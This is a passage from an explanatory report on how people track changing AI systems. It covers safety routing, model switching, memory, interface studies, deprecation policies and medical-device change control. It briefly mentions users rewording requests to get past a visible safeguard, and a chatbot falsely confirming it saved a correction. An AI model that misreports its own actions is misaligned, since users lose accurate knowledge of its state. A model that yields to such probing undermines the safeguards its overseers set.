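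Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could keep using its best model for research while hindering everyone else.

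Anthropic gave up the secrecy within about a day and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice goes away. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible one could be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and would let it release the model sooner.

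The explanation makes sense, but hiding the restriction from attackers also hides it from engineers whose harmless requests the software has misjudged. Those engineers can't appeal, reword the request or use another model, and they may even adopt a bad design because Claude suggested it. The visible version has a drawback too, as Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. It also addresses only some of the criticism, because Howard objected to the restriction itself and Willison would also have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

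Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that if a safety check blocks a request about cybersecurity, biology or the development of advanced language models, an Opus model may answer instead. Users now see a notice of the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

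These notices show users which model answered, but the cause of a switch may still be hard to find. The checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the same of the Opus models, which have their own fallbacks. If a toxicologist asks a harmless question, a file or an old memory about work could trigger a switch. If an earlier message caused the switch, returning to the original model may trigger it again because the message is still in the context.

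### From a router to a slider

In August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a slider for reasoning effort and began using one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick and deep answers (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Before this, the choice between two models had been hidden from these users. OpenAI says that moving the slider up should feel as though the model is taking more time, not as though a different model with its own style has taken over.

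The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* argues that users largely ignored the old model switcher, and questions whether a slider with five settings will help them more. Most Claude Code users stayed on the lower default effort even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, which supports this doubt.

Free users got a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a "Think" button. The button gives Luna more time but doesn't switch to a stronger model, and its name doesn't make this obvious. The Decoder says many people assume that "ChatGPT is ChatGPT" and don't realise how much the free and paid versions differ, but it gives no figures. The Decoder accepted OpenAI's reply that Luna was better than the previous free model, but a free model can improve and still be much weaker than the paid one. Someone who tries the free version and concludes that ChatGPT can't analyse a spreadsheet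 may be wrong about the paid version.

Even a model's full name doesn't always identify it. OpenAI tuned a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats but left the version in Codex and ChatGPT Work unchanged, so two colleagues who both use GPT-5.6 Sol could be using different versions.

### Can a chatbot report its own state?

Users can ask the chatbot these questions, but this can work only if the software gives the model the information. Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, and OpenAI suggests asking it what it remembers.

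A language model produces statements about itself the way it produces any other text, by choosing likely tokens based on its parameters and context. It has no general ability to look up the name of its own release or the position of a slider. If the software writes "You are GPT-5" into the context, the model can repeat the name. Without that line, it answers just as fluently but has to rely on its training, which may have included a lot of text about older models and nothing about the name its maker eventually chose.

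Repeating the question doesn't help much. If a model without the right information gives the same wrong name 95% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of giving that name ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰). The user might take this consistency as a sign that the model has the right information.

| Question | What could make the answer true | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which model are you? | The software puts the name in the context | A router changes the model but not the text |
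| What do you remember about me? | The software retrieves the relevant memories | Other memories exist but stay outside the context |
| Are you using high effort? | The software includes the setting | The model infers it from the conversation |
| Have you saved my correction? | A memory tool confirms that it has | The model agrees out of politeness and saves nothing |

The last row applies to the vegetarian. "Got it, I'll remember that" is a natural reply to a correction, and a model can produce it whether or not the product saves anything. Claude's messages about information it can't store may be more reliable, if they follow a failed attempt to save it. Users can check either message only by looking at the memory page or starting a new conversation.

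The safety router routed each message separately, so a user who received a strange reply and then asked "Which model are you?" might get a truthful answer about the model handling the new question, not the one that wrote the strange reply. Asking about the model can also affect which model answers. One message in Lex's log asked how the opinions of "Nexus" differed from those of the underlying language model, and the router sent that message to the safety model.

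The programmer whose Codex had slowed down avoided these problems by reading the log, where the software had recorded the model's name alongside the response. The name therefore didn't depend on what GPT-5.2 would have written about itself.

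## Which interface designs keep a learning system's state visible?

The programmer whose Codex had slowed down found out which model was answering by reading a detailed log that few people would think to open. Designers have tried to put such information where ordinary users will see it, or to build systems whose users need less of it. Some designs teach people how the system works, some show its current state or the reasons for its behavior, and some limit what it can change without the user's approval.

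### Teaching people how the system works

In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested whether a short lesson could improve people's mental models. They built an internet radio service called AuPair. A user started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs, saying what was wrong with one (such as "too mellow"), or entering words that the station should prefer or avoid. The 62 participants used AuPair in their own time over five days, and only one had a background in computer science.

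Everyone got a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty people also got 15 minutes on how AuPair chose its music, including how it decided that two artists were similar. This relied on tf-idf, a common measure of a word's importance. In its usual form, a word's weight for an artist is

(number of times the word describes the artist) × ln(*N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of artists and *n* is the number that the word describes. AuPair had about 5,300 artists. Suppose "oldies" describes 1,000 of them and "Merseybeat" only 20. One mention of "Merseybeat" then has a weight of 5.6, compared with 1.7 for "oldies", so a listener who wants more music like the Beatles should use the rarer word. Somebody who knows only where to type the words has no reason to prefer it.

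The researchers measured understanding with six multiple-choice questions. Each answer scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4. People who had taken the extra lesson scored higher straight afterwards and were still ahead five days later.

Using AuPair did not noticeably improve either group's scores. But the group without the lesson became more confident that they understood AuPair, going from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, and ended up about as confident as the group with the lesson. As with the office display that showed whether managers were free, experience alone did little to correct people's beliefs about how the system worked.

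The lesson's practical benefits are less certain. The two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the music. People whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to think that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort, but the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in answers. The lesson did not make AuPair feel more demanding to use. Of the 30 people who took it, 22 gained confidence with computers in general, compared with 16 of the 32 people who didn't take it. Kulesza and colleagues tested the 22 of 30 against an even split, but a direct comparison of the two groups falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

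A lesson like this explains the rule a system learns by, which would help the viewer who thought pressing "dislike" counted for more than watching a clip to the end. It can't show users what the system has learned from them since. It also goes out of date when the maker changes the rule, as OpenAI has done twice with ChatGPT's memory.

### Letting users correct the reason

Users usually correct a learning system by correcting its answer and hoping that it learns the right thing from the correction. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) proposed that the system explain each prediction and let users correct the explanation.

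The spam filter that blocked a phrase when its user wanted to block a shop also sent a friend's invitation to the junk folder. With an ordinary filter, the user can move the invitation out of the folder, but the filter may not identify the phrase as the cause. With explanatory debugging, the filter would show the phrase as its reason for blocking the invitation, and the user could tell it to ignore the phrase in all later messages.

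In the researchers' experiment, explanatory debugging raised people's understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people who used a traditional learning system. Both figures are relative. For example, if the comparison group had answered four out of ten questions correctly, a 52% improvement would mean about six out of ten. "Up to twice" is the best result, so the typical gain in efficiency may have been smaller.

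The method works only if people can recognise and change the system's reasons. They can do this when the reasons are words in an email. In the experiment with messages about religion and atheism, people improved a text classifier by deleting irrelevant words. A large language model has billions of parameters and no such list of reasons. Its stored memory comes closest, because a user can read an entry such as "is vegetarian" and correct it. For images, explanations can fail to reveal a spurious cue that nobody suspects.

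### A panel for the autopilot's reasons

More information on the screen can help users predict a system, but it also gives them more to read. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested this at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: pressing buttons when lights came on, tuning a radio when they heard their call sign, keeping a drifting circle on a target and managing the fuel in two tanks.

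An automatic assistant could take over any of the tasks. It estimated the aviator's workload from a table of 192 task combinations and acted when the estimate became too high or too low. The researchers call this adaptive automation, but the assistant followed a fixed rule and learned nothing about the aviator.

The experiment varied the display and the way tasks passed between aviator and assistant. The transparent display had a panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits at which the assistant would act, and gave aviators some influence over its decisions. The opaque display showed only the switches that turned automation on and off for each task. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a change and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handoffs, the assistant took tasks over and gave them back by itself. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each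 of the four combinations.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the opaque display with voluntary handoffs worked best and should be the default. They write that the transparent display increased workload, made multitasking less efficient and left aviators with a poorer understanding of what would happen next. However, the averages in their results do not match this account.

| Measure (higher is better) | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
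|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Responding to lights | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Radio task | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Multitasking and prediction were clearly better with the transparent display. The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a larger number meant a higher workload (the table undoes this). They may later have read some of the reversed scores as if larger still meant better. The aviators rated their workload between 60 and 62 out of 100 in all four conditions. If the averages are right, the only clear argument for hiding the panel is that aviators understood the current situation somewhat better without it.

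The evidence for voluntary handoffs is stronger. One question about the situation tested whether aviators knew the system's state, specifically which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Scores for understanding were 0.82 and 0.85 when aviators worked the switches themselves, but 0.57 and 0.70 when the assistant did. The panel didn't make up for a forced handoff, and the lowest score, 0.57, came when the two were combined. Voluntary handoffs may help because people remember a change better if they had to approve it.

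Aviators also spent less time watching the automated fuel task when handoffs were voluntary. The researchers treat this as a sign of better trust, but questionnaire responses showed no reliable difference in trust. Watching less was not necessarily wise either, because the assistant was designed to score only about 80% on that task, roughly like a novice.

The sessions took place at a desk and lasted ten minutes. Because the panel combined several kinds of information, the experiment can't show which part helped or whether a simpler panel would have worked as well. In Trujillo and Gregory's earlier flight experiments, displays of how much control remained made flying more mentally demanding, so the benefit of a display probably depends on what it shows.

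### Robots that signal what they have learned

A robot can also use movement, sound and touch to show what it has learned. In *A Survey of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Soheil Habibian and colleagues reviewed ways for robots to convey this to the person teaching them. They found that people can teach better and trust the robot more when engineers develop the robot's learning method and its signals together.

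Someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee might guide it across a table, keeping the cup upright and happening to keep it low. If the robot displays its planned path through a headset before moving, the teacher can see whether it will tilt the cup. But a low path could mean either that the robot has learned to stay close to the table or that it has just copied the demonstration. The teacher could find out which by asking it to plan a path over an obstacle.

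Teaching a robot this way has an advantage over using a learning thermostat, because the teacher is there to see the result of a correction within seconds. Better teaching is more useful evidence for an interface design than greater trust, because a reassuring signal could raise trust in a robot that had learned the wrong thing.

### When a menu should stay still

Designers can also reduce how much users must track by making the system change less. Researchers have studied this most precisely with adaptive menus, which move commands to where users can reach them faster. Accurate predictions of which commands a user will want save time, but users who had learned where a command was have to search for it again after it moves.

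In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), Leah Findlater and Joanna McGrenere had 27 people use a fixed menu, one that the software rearranged, and one that they could rearrange themselves. People were faster with the fixed menu than with the one the software rearranged, and most preferred the menu they could rearrange themselves.

An adaptive interface's accuracy matters as well as its predictability. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008), Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues varied the two separately. Improving either made people more satisfied, but improving accuracy had the larger effect on how fast they worked and how much they used the adaptive part. People may therefore accept an interface that is harder to predict if it is right often enough.

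Hui, Partridge and Boutilier, in *A Probabilistic Mental Model for Estimating Disruption*, turned this trade-off into a calculation. Their software estimates how strongly a user believes that a command is in a particular place. The strength of the belief is

*M* = 1 − *H* / *H*ₘₐₓ.

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of how widely the user's guesses are spread, and *H*ₘₐₓ is its value when every place seems equally likely. For a menu with 20 places, *M* is 0 for a user who has no idea, 0.77 for one who thinks two places are equally likely and rules out the rest, and 1 for one who is certain. A user who is certain of the wrong place also has an *M* of 1, because the formula measures confidence, not accuracy.

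In experiments with 48 people, moving a command to the top of the menu added an estimated 2.8 × *M* seconds of searching, and hiding it added an estimated 6.0 × *M* + 2.9 seconds. The people who knew the menu best therefore lost the most time when it changed.

The software then compares this cost with the time that the change will save. For a single command, and ignoring the others that shift to make room, the value of moving it is

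*w*ₛ × Σ γʰ*S* − *w*ₐ × Σ γʰ(1 − α)ʰ*D*.

*S* is the time saved at each use, *D* is the initial disruption, and *h* counts future uses. The discount γ gives later uses less weight, and α is the rate at which the user learns the new place. The weights *w*ₛ and *w*ₐ add up to 1 and reflect how much the user cares about speed and about stability. The software makes the change only if the result is positive.

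With the researchers' settings (γ = 0.95, α = 0.5 and 50 future uses), the sums come to about 17.5 × *S* and 0.9 × *D*. If a user cares equally about speed and stability and is certain where a command is, moving it to the top is worthwhile only if it saves more than 0.14 seconds per use. If the same user barely knows where it is (*M* = 0.2), a saving of 0.03 seconds is enough. For a user who is certain of the location and gives stability nine times as much weight as speed, the saving would have to exceed 1.3 seconds, so the command would almost always stay where it is.

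Eight people tried the system and three alternatives, including a split menu, which shows the four most-used commands at the top and keeps the rest in a fixed order. In one part of the experiment, people used some commands much more than others, and in the other part, every command was equally likely.

| Menu | Average time, unequal use | Average time, equal use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, in the best order | 1.5 s | 2.3 s |
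| Split menu | 1.8 s | 3.3 s |
| Weighs savings against disruption | 1.8 s | 2.9 s |
| Moves four commands at random | 3.0 s | 3.3 s |

The fixed menu had an unfair advantage under unequal use because the researchers had sorted it by how often people would need each command. It was still the fastest under equal use, when no order was best, presumably because nothing moved. Hui and colleagues' system beat the split menu in some comparisons under equal use. Participants' ratings of frustration and ease of use did not differ significantly. All of these results are rough because the study had eight participants.

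Copying commands to a convenient place, as another system by Gajos and colleagues did, can avoid much of the problem, because the originals stay where they were and what the user has already learned remains true. A chatbot provider could similarly leave an old model available next to a new one. The full calculation would be much harder for a chatbot, since the provider would have to estimate people's beliefs about behaviour that has no fixed location or name.

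### Suggesting a new schedule

A thermostat could also propose a new schedule and wait for its owner to accept it. ThermoCoach, which Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues (2016) studied in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, worked this way. It used sensors to learn when a home was usually empty, then emailed the household three possible schedules next to the current one. Each proposal came with an estimated saving (5%, 7% or 10%) and a plain statement of how comfort would change. People could activate a schedule with one click, edit it first or ignore the email.

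The researchers compared three groups of homes with Nest thermostats over a summer. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, another used Nest's automatic learning, and the third programmed it by hand with suggestions from ThermoCoach. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the group that programmed by hand without suggestions and 12.4% more than the group with automatic learning. The thesis *ThermoCoach* reports that the system's schedules cut energy costs by 5%, while Nest's schedules increased them.

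Eight of the 13 homes that received suggestions adopted a new schedule. Across all three groups, 15 homes had started with a constant temperature all day, and six of these received suggestions. All six began using a more economical temperature for part of the day, and none of the other nine did. If the suggestions had made no difference, the chance that the six homes that changed would be exactly the six that received suggestions would be about 1 in 5,000.

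The suggestions also corrected some beliefs about heating and cooling. One man had grown up believing that keeping a thermostat at one setting was most efficient. He was surprised to see a varying schedule described as more economical, and chose the mildest option to find out whether it was. Another participant accepted the most economical schedule but narrowed its temperature range because he still suspected that a steady temperature used less energy.

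It is less clear how much of the saving came from asking permission. ThermoCoach based its schedules on when people were at home, while Nest based its automatic schedule on how they turned the dial. A thermostat that silently applied ThermoCoach's schedules might have saved as much energy or more, since the five homes that declined them would have had no choice. But the people in those homes had reasons that the sensors could not detect. Some kept pets, and ThermoCoach suggested 87°F for a house with rabbits. One woman refused a warmer bedroom because she was already having hot flushes.

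People can approve a change without knowing what they have approved. One woman accepted a schedule that raised the temperature to 83°F at certain times. She repeatedly saw 83°F on the thermostat and turned it down, and didn't learn that it was part of her schedule until the researchers interviewed her at the end of the study. In another home, an error kept the new schedule from activating, and nobody noticed that the old one was still running. A third participant said he would not believe the promised 10% saving until he saw figures from his own home. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that such a system report what happened after a change.

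### Trust without understanding

An explanation can make people trust a system more without helping them predict it. Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this with a language model and 308 participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Supporting explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

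These explanations were about the answer, not the model's state, and a model can write a convincing case for something false. The result is consistent with the benefits of explanatory debugging, in which users see what the classifier used and can change it, but it does mean that trust and satisfaction are poor measures of whether a display works. Social media users were sometimes more satisfied with a slider that did nothing, and AuPair's users became more confident without understanding it better. A more useful test is to ask people what the system will do next and compare their answers with what it does.

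There is little evidence on whether the displays in current chatbots meet this standard. The published figures for ChatGPT's memory measure how often it follows a user's preferences, not whether users know what it has stored. Source lists and labels that name the model seem sensible, but a company would have to test separately whether they help people predict the chatbot's next answer.

Users may also ignore the information. Most Claude Code users stayed on the lower default effort after Anthropic added notices about it, and one ThermoCoach participant couldn't remember receiving the email. More notices might not help. Cursor could sometimes release a new version of Composer every five hours. At that rate, announcing every version would produce about 34 notices a week, and users could easily miss the important ones.

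A notice is more likely to be useful when the user is already dealing with its subject. The woman with the 83°F schedule suggested that ThermoCoach message people who keep overriding a schedule and offer them a different one. Her suggestion fits the Nest researchers' proposal to explain a system in small pieces during ordinary tasks. It would also limit messages, since households happy with their schedules would receive none. Neither proposal has had a proper trial, and messages triggered by repeated overrides would not reach people who have given up correcting the schedule.

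### How much of the official advice has support?

Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) turns ideas like these into 18 general recommendations. Microsoft researchers had 49 design practitioners check them against 20 products. This tested whether designers could understand and apply the guidelines, but it didn't measure whether following them gave users more accurate mental models. The experiments on individual designs provide some evidence of that.

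| Microsoft's recommendation | Most relevant evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear why the system did what it did | Explanatory debugging improved understanding; explanations from a language model also increased reliance on wrong answers | Depends on the explanation |
| Support efficient correction | People using explanatory debugging corrected mistakes up to twice as efficiently | Good for simple classifiers |
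| Update and adapt cautiously | Fixed menus were faster than changing ones; compatible updates helped players of the Marvin game | Good in small tasks |
| Convey the consequences of user actions | ThermoCoach showed estimated savings and comfort, and 8 of 13 homes changed their schedule | Promising, but not tested separately |
| Provide global controls | People sometimes liked a control that did nothing | Satisfaction alone is weak evidence |
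| Notify users about changes | Most Claude Code users kept the lower default despite notices | Little evidence that notices are enough |

The evidence about notices is especially limited because notices can vary widely in content. Some people in Wang and Yin's experiments seemed to assume that an update was an improvement, so a notice that says only "We have updated the model" could make a mismatch worse. A doctor could act on "The model is now less reliable for elderly patients", but the developer would have to know about the problem to include it in a notice.

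The mental models chapter of Google's *People + AI Guidebook* advises designers to tell users that a system will adapt, introduce it in stages, and plan for people and the system to learn from each other. It also recommends explaining a feature's benefit rather than the technology behind it. AuPair's extra lesson instead taught people about the technology, including word weights and acoustic features, and gave them a more accurate understanding that lasted for the whole study.

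The two can be compatible if they have different purposes. A listener who just wants some music may need to know only that the station will adjust to their ratings, and the lesson didn't make people significantly more satisfied. Someone who wants to fix a station that keeps playing the wrong songs needs to know what the ratings change. A short introduction with a fuller explanation available later would serve both listeners. However, a person taught AuPair's participants for 15 minutes, and a help page that users had to find themselves might work less well.

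## What can developers and regulators do beyond the interface?

Some problems need changes behind the interface. A help page can explain how a system learns, but it can't restore a version the provider has withdrawn or show which model wrote last month's answers. Developers can keep versions fixed, announce and test changes, and store records, and regulators can require some of this.

### Pinning a version

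Developers who build on a provider's model can often pin it, which means requesting one exact version instead of the newest. For example, OpenAI's "gpt-5-2025-08-07" has its release date in its name, so a program that requests it should get the same parameters in March as in October. Pinning addresses mismatches about which version is active and keeps users' knowledge of the model's weaknesses valid for longer.

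However, pinning doesn't show what the model has learned. It also keeps only the parameters constant, so it wouldn't have prevented any of the six faults in Anthropic's postmortems.

Some model names refer to different versions over time. Google distinguishes between stable names, whose models "usually don't change", and "latest" names, which it switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. According to Google's release notes, "gemini-flash-latest" switched models in January 2026 and again in May. A program that used this name all year could have started behaving differently even though nobody had edited it.

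### When providers retire a version

A pinned version lasts only as long as the provider runs it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models to make room for new ones. It acknowledges that this forces users to switch models and takes away models that researchers were comparing. The three companies give developers different amounts of warning.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
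|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for general models, three for specialised ones, sometimes two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | Two weeks for previews |
| Planning ahead | Programs can look up a model's shutdown date | Current models have an earliest retirement date, typically a year after release | Some models have a published timeline |
| Requests for an old model | Fail after shutdown | Fail after retirement | Often go to a newer model |

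Developers don't always get the stated minimum notice before a model is shut down. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1, a general model, in January 2027. This gave developers three months' notice instead of six, and OpenAI's list of retirements doesn't include a reason.

Google creates a different problem by redirecting requests from one model to another. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December 2026, 29 days after announcing the change. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and by 8 October was sending requests for it to its successor.

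A failed request stops the program, which is inconvenient but hard for the developer to miss, whereas a redirected request keeps the program running on a different model from the one named in the code. A developer who missed the announcement would then have the false belief that pinning should prevent. But errors aren't a complete solution, because an application can hide them from its users, as the app that called every dog a golden retriever did.

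The same company can do both. On Google Cloud, a separate service for businesses, a request for a retired model typically returns an error. Retirement dates can differ too. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer found no shutdown date for the model in one set of Google's documents and 20 October 2026 in another. In *Clarification needed*, another developer asked whether the name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after OpenAI shut down the dated version behind it. OpenAI's list now includes both names.

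### Chat users have less control

Chat app users can pick from a menu of models but can't pin a version, and models tend to leave the menu before developers lose access to them. gend.co's *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models* reported that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but stay available to developers. OpenAI lists two dated versions of GPT-4o as available until 14 January 2027, eleven months later. According to Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the menu of Anthropic's chat app on 15 May 2026, while developers could use it until 30 November.

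A user with a long GPT-4o conversation could still read the old messages after February, but a different model would write the next reply. If that reply seemed colder, the user might think they had said something wrong.

People who can't pin a version rely mainly on release notes, which list what changed and when. These notes help users tell which version is active and, if they are specific, can also help them understand what it has learned. When Google announced that Gemini 4 Carbon would replace Gemini 4 Argon, it warned that Carbon might think for longer on complex tasks, making answers slower and more expensive. Developers can check for that. Google didn't say in the announcement which questions Argon got right but Carbon gets wrong, and it may not know.

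### Testing the cases that users rely on

A regression test runs a new version on saved cases that the old one handled correctly. OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on both models before they switch, and Anthropic recommends testing well before the old model's retirement date.

The choice of test cases matters more than their number. In the earlier hospital example, the updated model's 20 mistakes were all on the 200 elderly patients. If the hospital tested the model on 30 elderly patients, it would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of seeing at least one of these mistakes. Testing it on a thousand younger patients would reveal none. Regression tests can therefore keep what users know about a system from becoming outdated, but only if somebody has asked users what they rely on.

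Testing language models has become harder in one respect. The newest version of Anthropic's API no longer lets developers reduce random variation by setting the temperature to 0, and Google began phasing out the setting in July 2026. If the old and new versions of a model both answer each of 30 test questions correctly 90% of the time, a single run of the new version would produce about three failures even though it is no worse than the old one. Developers therefore have to run each question several times.

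### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged rollout, the provider gives a new version to a small share of users first and watches for problems. Suppose a service handles a million tasks a day and sends 1% of them to a new version whose success rate has fallen from 80% to 77%. The provider needs about 2,900 tasks on each version to detect the fall, so one day's 10,000 tasks on the new version are enough if the provider can tell which ones failed. In that day, the new version causes about 300 extra failures, compared with 30,000 if everyone had received it at once.

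Real users create conditions that testers forget, such as leaving a session idle for an hour, so developers can use a staged rollout to limit how many people an unexpected change affects. But during the rollout, two colleagues can be using different versions under the same name without knowing it. Each could reasonably reject the other's correct description of how the system behaves.

### A record of each answer

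That disagreement would be easy to settle if each answer came with a record of the model, version and settings that produced it, like the log that revealed the switch in Codex. The record would show which version was active, even months later. To show why a vegetarian got a chicken recipe, it would also need to include the stored memories and other context, though it still wouldn't show what the parameters had learned.

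Anthropic lets developers download their usage by model, which would show that a company still depends on an old version but not which model wrote a particular answer. In July 2026, Google added a page where developers can view logs of supported requests. Developers who store the model's name with each answer can also show it to users, but these services don't require them to.

### Change control plans for medical devices

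In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and again before significant changes. Repeated review is slow for a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without applying again.

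The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a three-part plan in which the maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker also states how often updates will happen, whether the software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same ones. The current edition (2025) keeps the three parts.

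One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The new version has to produce significantly fewer of them, and it may not be worse than the original at detecting real emergencies by more than a set amount. If it passes, the maker can release it, update the label and inform users, but if it fails because of the change itself, the maker may not release it. If the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin, the maker has to apply again before advertising this, because the plan didn't cover it.

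The 2024 text recommends that the label mention the plan and warn users that updates may alter the device's performance, inputs or use. It also recommends that, after an update, the label describe the change, the data behind it and the current performance. The law allows the FDA to require suitable labelling for a device with a plan. If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA can take legal action, including seizing the device.

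### How many devices have a plan?

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found predetermined change control plans for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 74% of the plans included a publicly reported way of notifying users. Most of these relied on labels or instructions. Only 33% of these used notices in the interface, so roughly a quarter of all the plans mentioned a notice that a doctor would see while using the device.

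*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share, with plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 for 2023 and 2025 combined. The researchers probably selected devices or identified plans differently, but both studies found that a large majority of devices had no plan.

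Plans may be becoming more common. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* counted, in one quarter, 12 authorisations that referred to a plan. Dabek and colleagues' total averages about four a quarter from the third quarter of 2023, when the first plan appeared, to the end of 2025.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act calls the company that makes an AI system its provider and an organisation that uses it a deployer, so a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool is a deployer. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to list any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had planned when the system was first assessed. Most diagnostic software that needs an outside assessment as a medical device counts as high-risk.

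A substantial change normally requires a new assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 43 exempts changes the provider planned and documented at the start. This is close to the American approach, but the Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider has to define those changes.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop.

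Suppose a tool wrongly clears 100 patients with early lung disease. Doctors find the disease in 40 of them by other means, and the hospital records the other 60 as healthy. If the provider retrains the tool on those records, the tool learns to treat signs of early disease as healthy. A test based on the same records would count the 60 wrong answers as correct. The provider could reduce the problem by arranging further examinations for a random sample of the patients the tool cleared. The doctors may be wrong about what the tool learns from, because they don't expect their decision not to order another scan to become training data.

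Neither duty applied to medical devices at the end of 2026. The Act as adopted set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in such products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028.

### A diagnostic tool that changes every quarter

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, shows how an update works under an American plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The plan also required checking that the retrained version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

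Now imagine a similar tool that its maker retrains every quarter. A doctor who reads everything available to her would know roughly the following.

| | United States, if the maker follows the FDA's advice | EU, once the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Before an update | The tool may change; a public summary lists the planned changes and tests | The instructions list the changes planned at the first assessment |
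| After an update | The label describes the change and the tool's current performance | The instructions state the tool's accuracy, but Article 13 doesn't require a message about each update |

The FDA recommends leaving planned changes off the label until they are in the available version, because they could confuse users, but the EU wants them in the instructions from the start. A European doctor who reads that the tool will work with a second brand of scanner might assume that it already does, while an American doctor who reads only the label won't know that the change is planned.

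Neither approach guarantees that the doctor will learn what she most needs to know. Suppose January's version detects 900 of 1,000 sick patients and April's detects 910. The new label correctly shows that sensitivity has risen from 90% to 91%. But if both versions detect the same 850 patients, April's version misses 50 that January's detected. If most of those 50 are elderly, her rule about trusting the tool with elderly patients has become unsafe. Testing the tool separately on elderly patients would reveal this, but the maker might not think to do so.

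Small losses can also add up. If each version may be two points less sensitive than the one before, four updates in a year could lower sensitivity by eight points even if each one stayed within that limit. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

The most useful ideas for the doctor are in an appendix of questions the FDA suggests makers consider. These include whether users will see the version when they look at a result, whether they can refuse an update, whether the maker can reverse it, and whether the maker will run earlier patients' data through the new version and report important differences. The doctor would learn far more from hearing that four of her patients from last quarter would now get a different result than from hearing that sensitivity rose by one point. However, the FDA only asks makers to consider these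 measures, and they can decide against them.

### Devices built on another company's model

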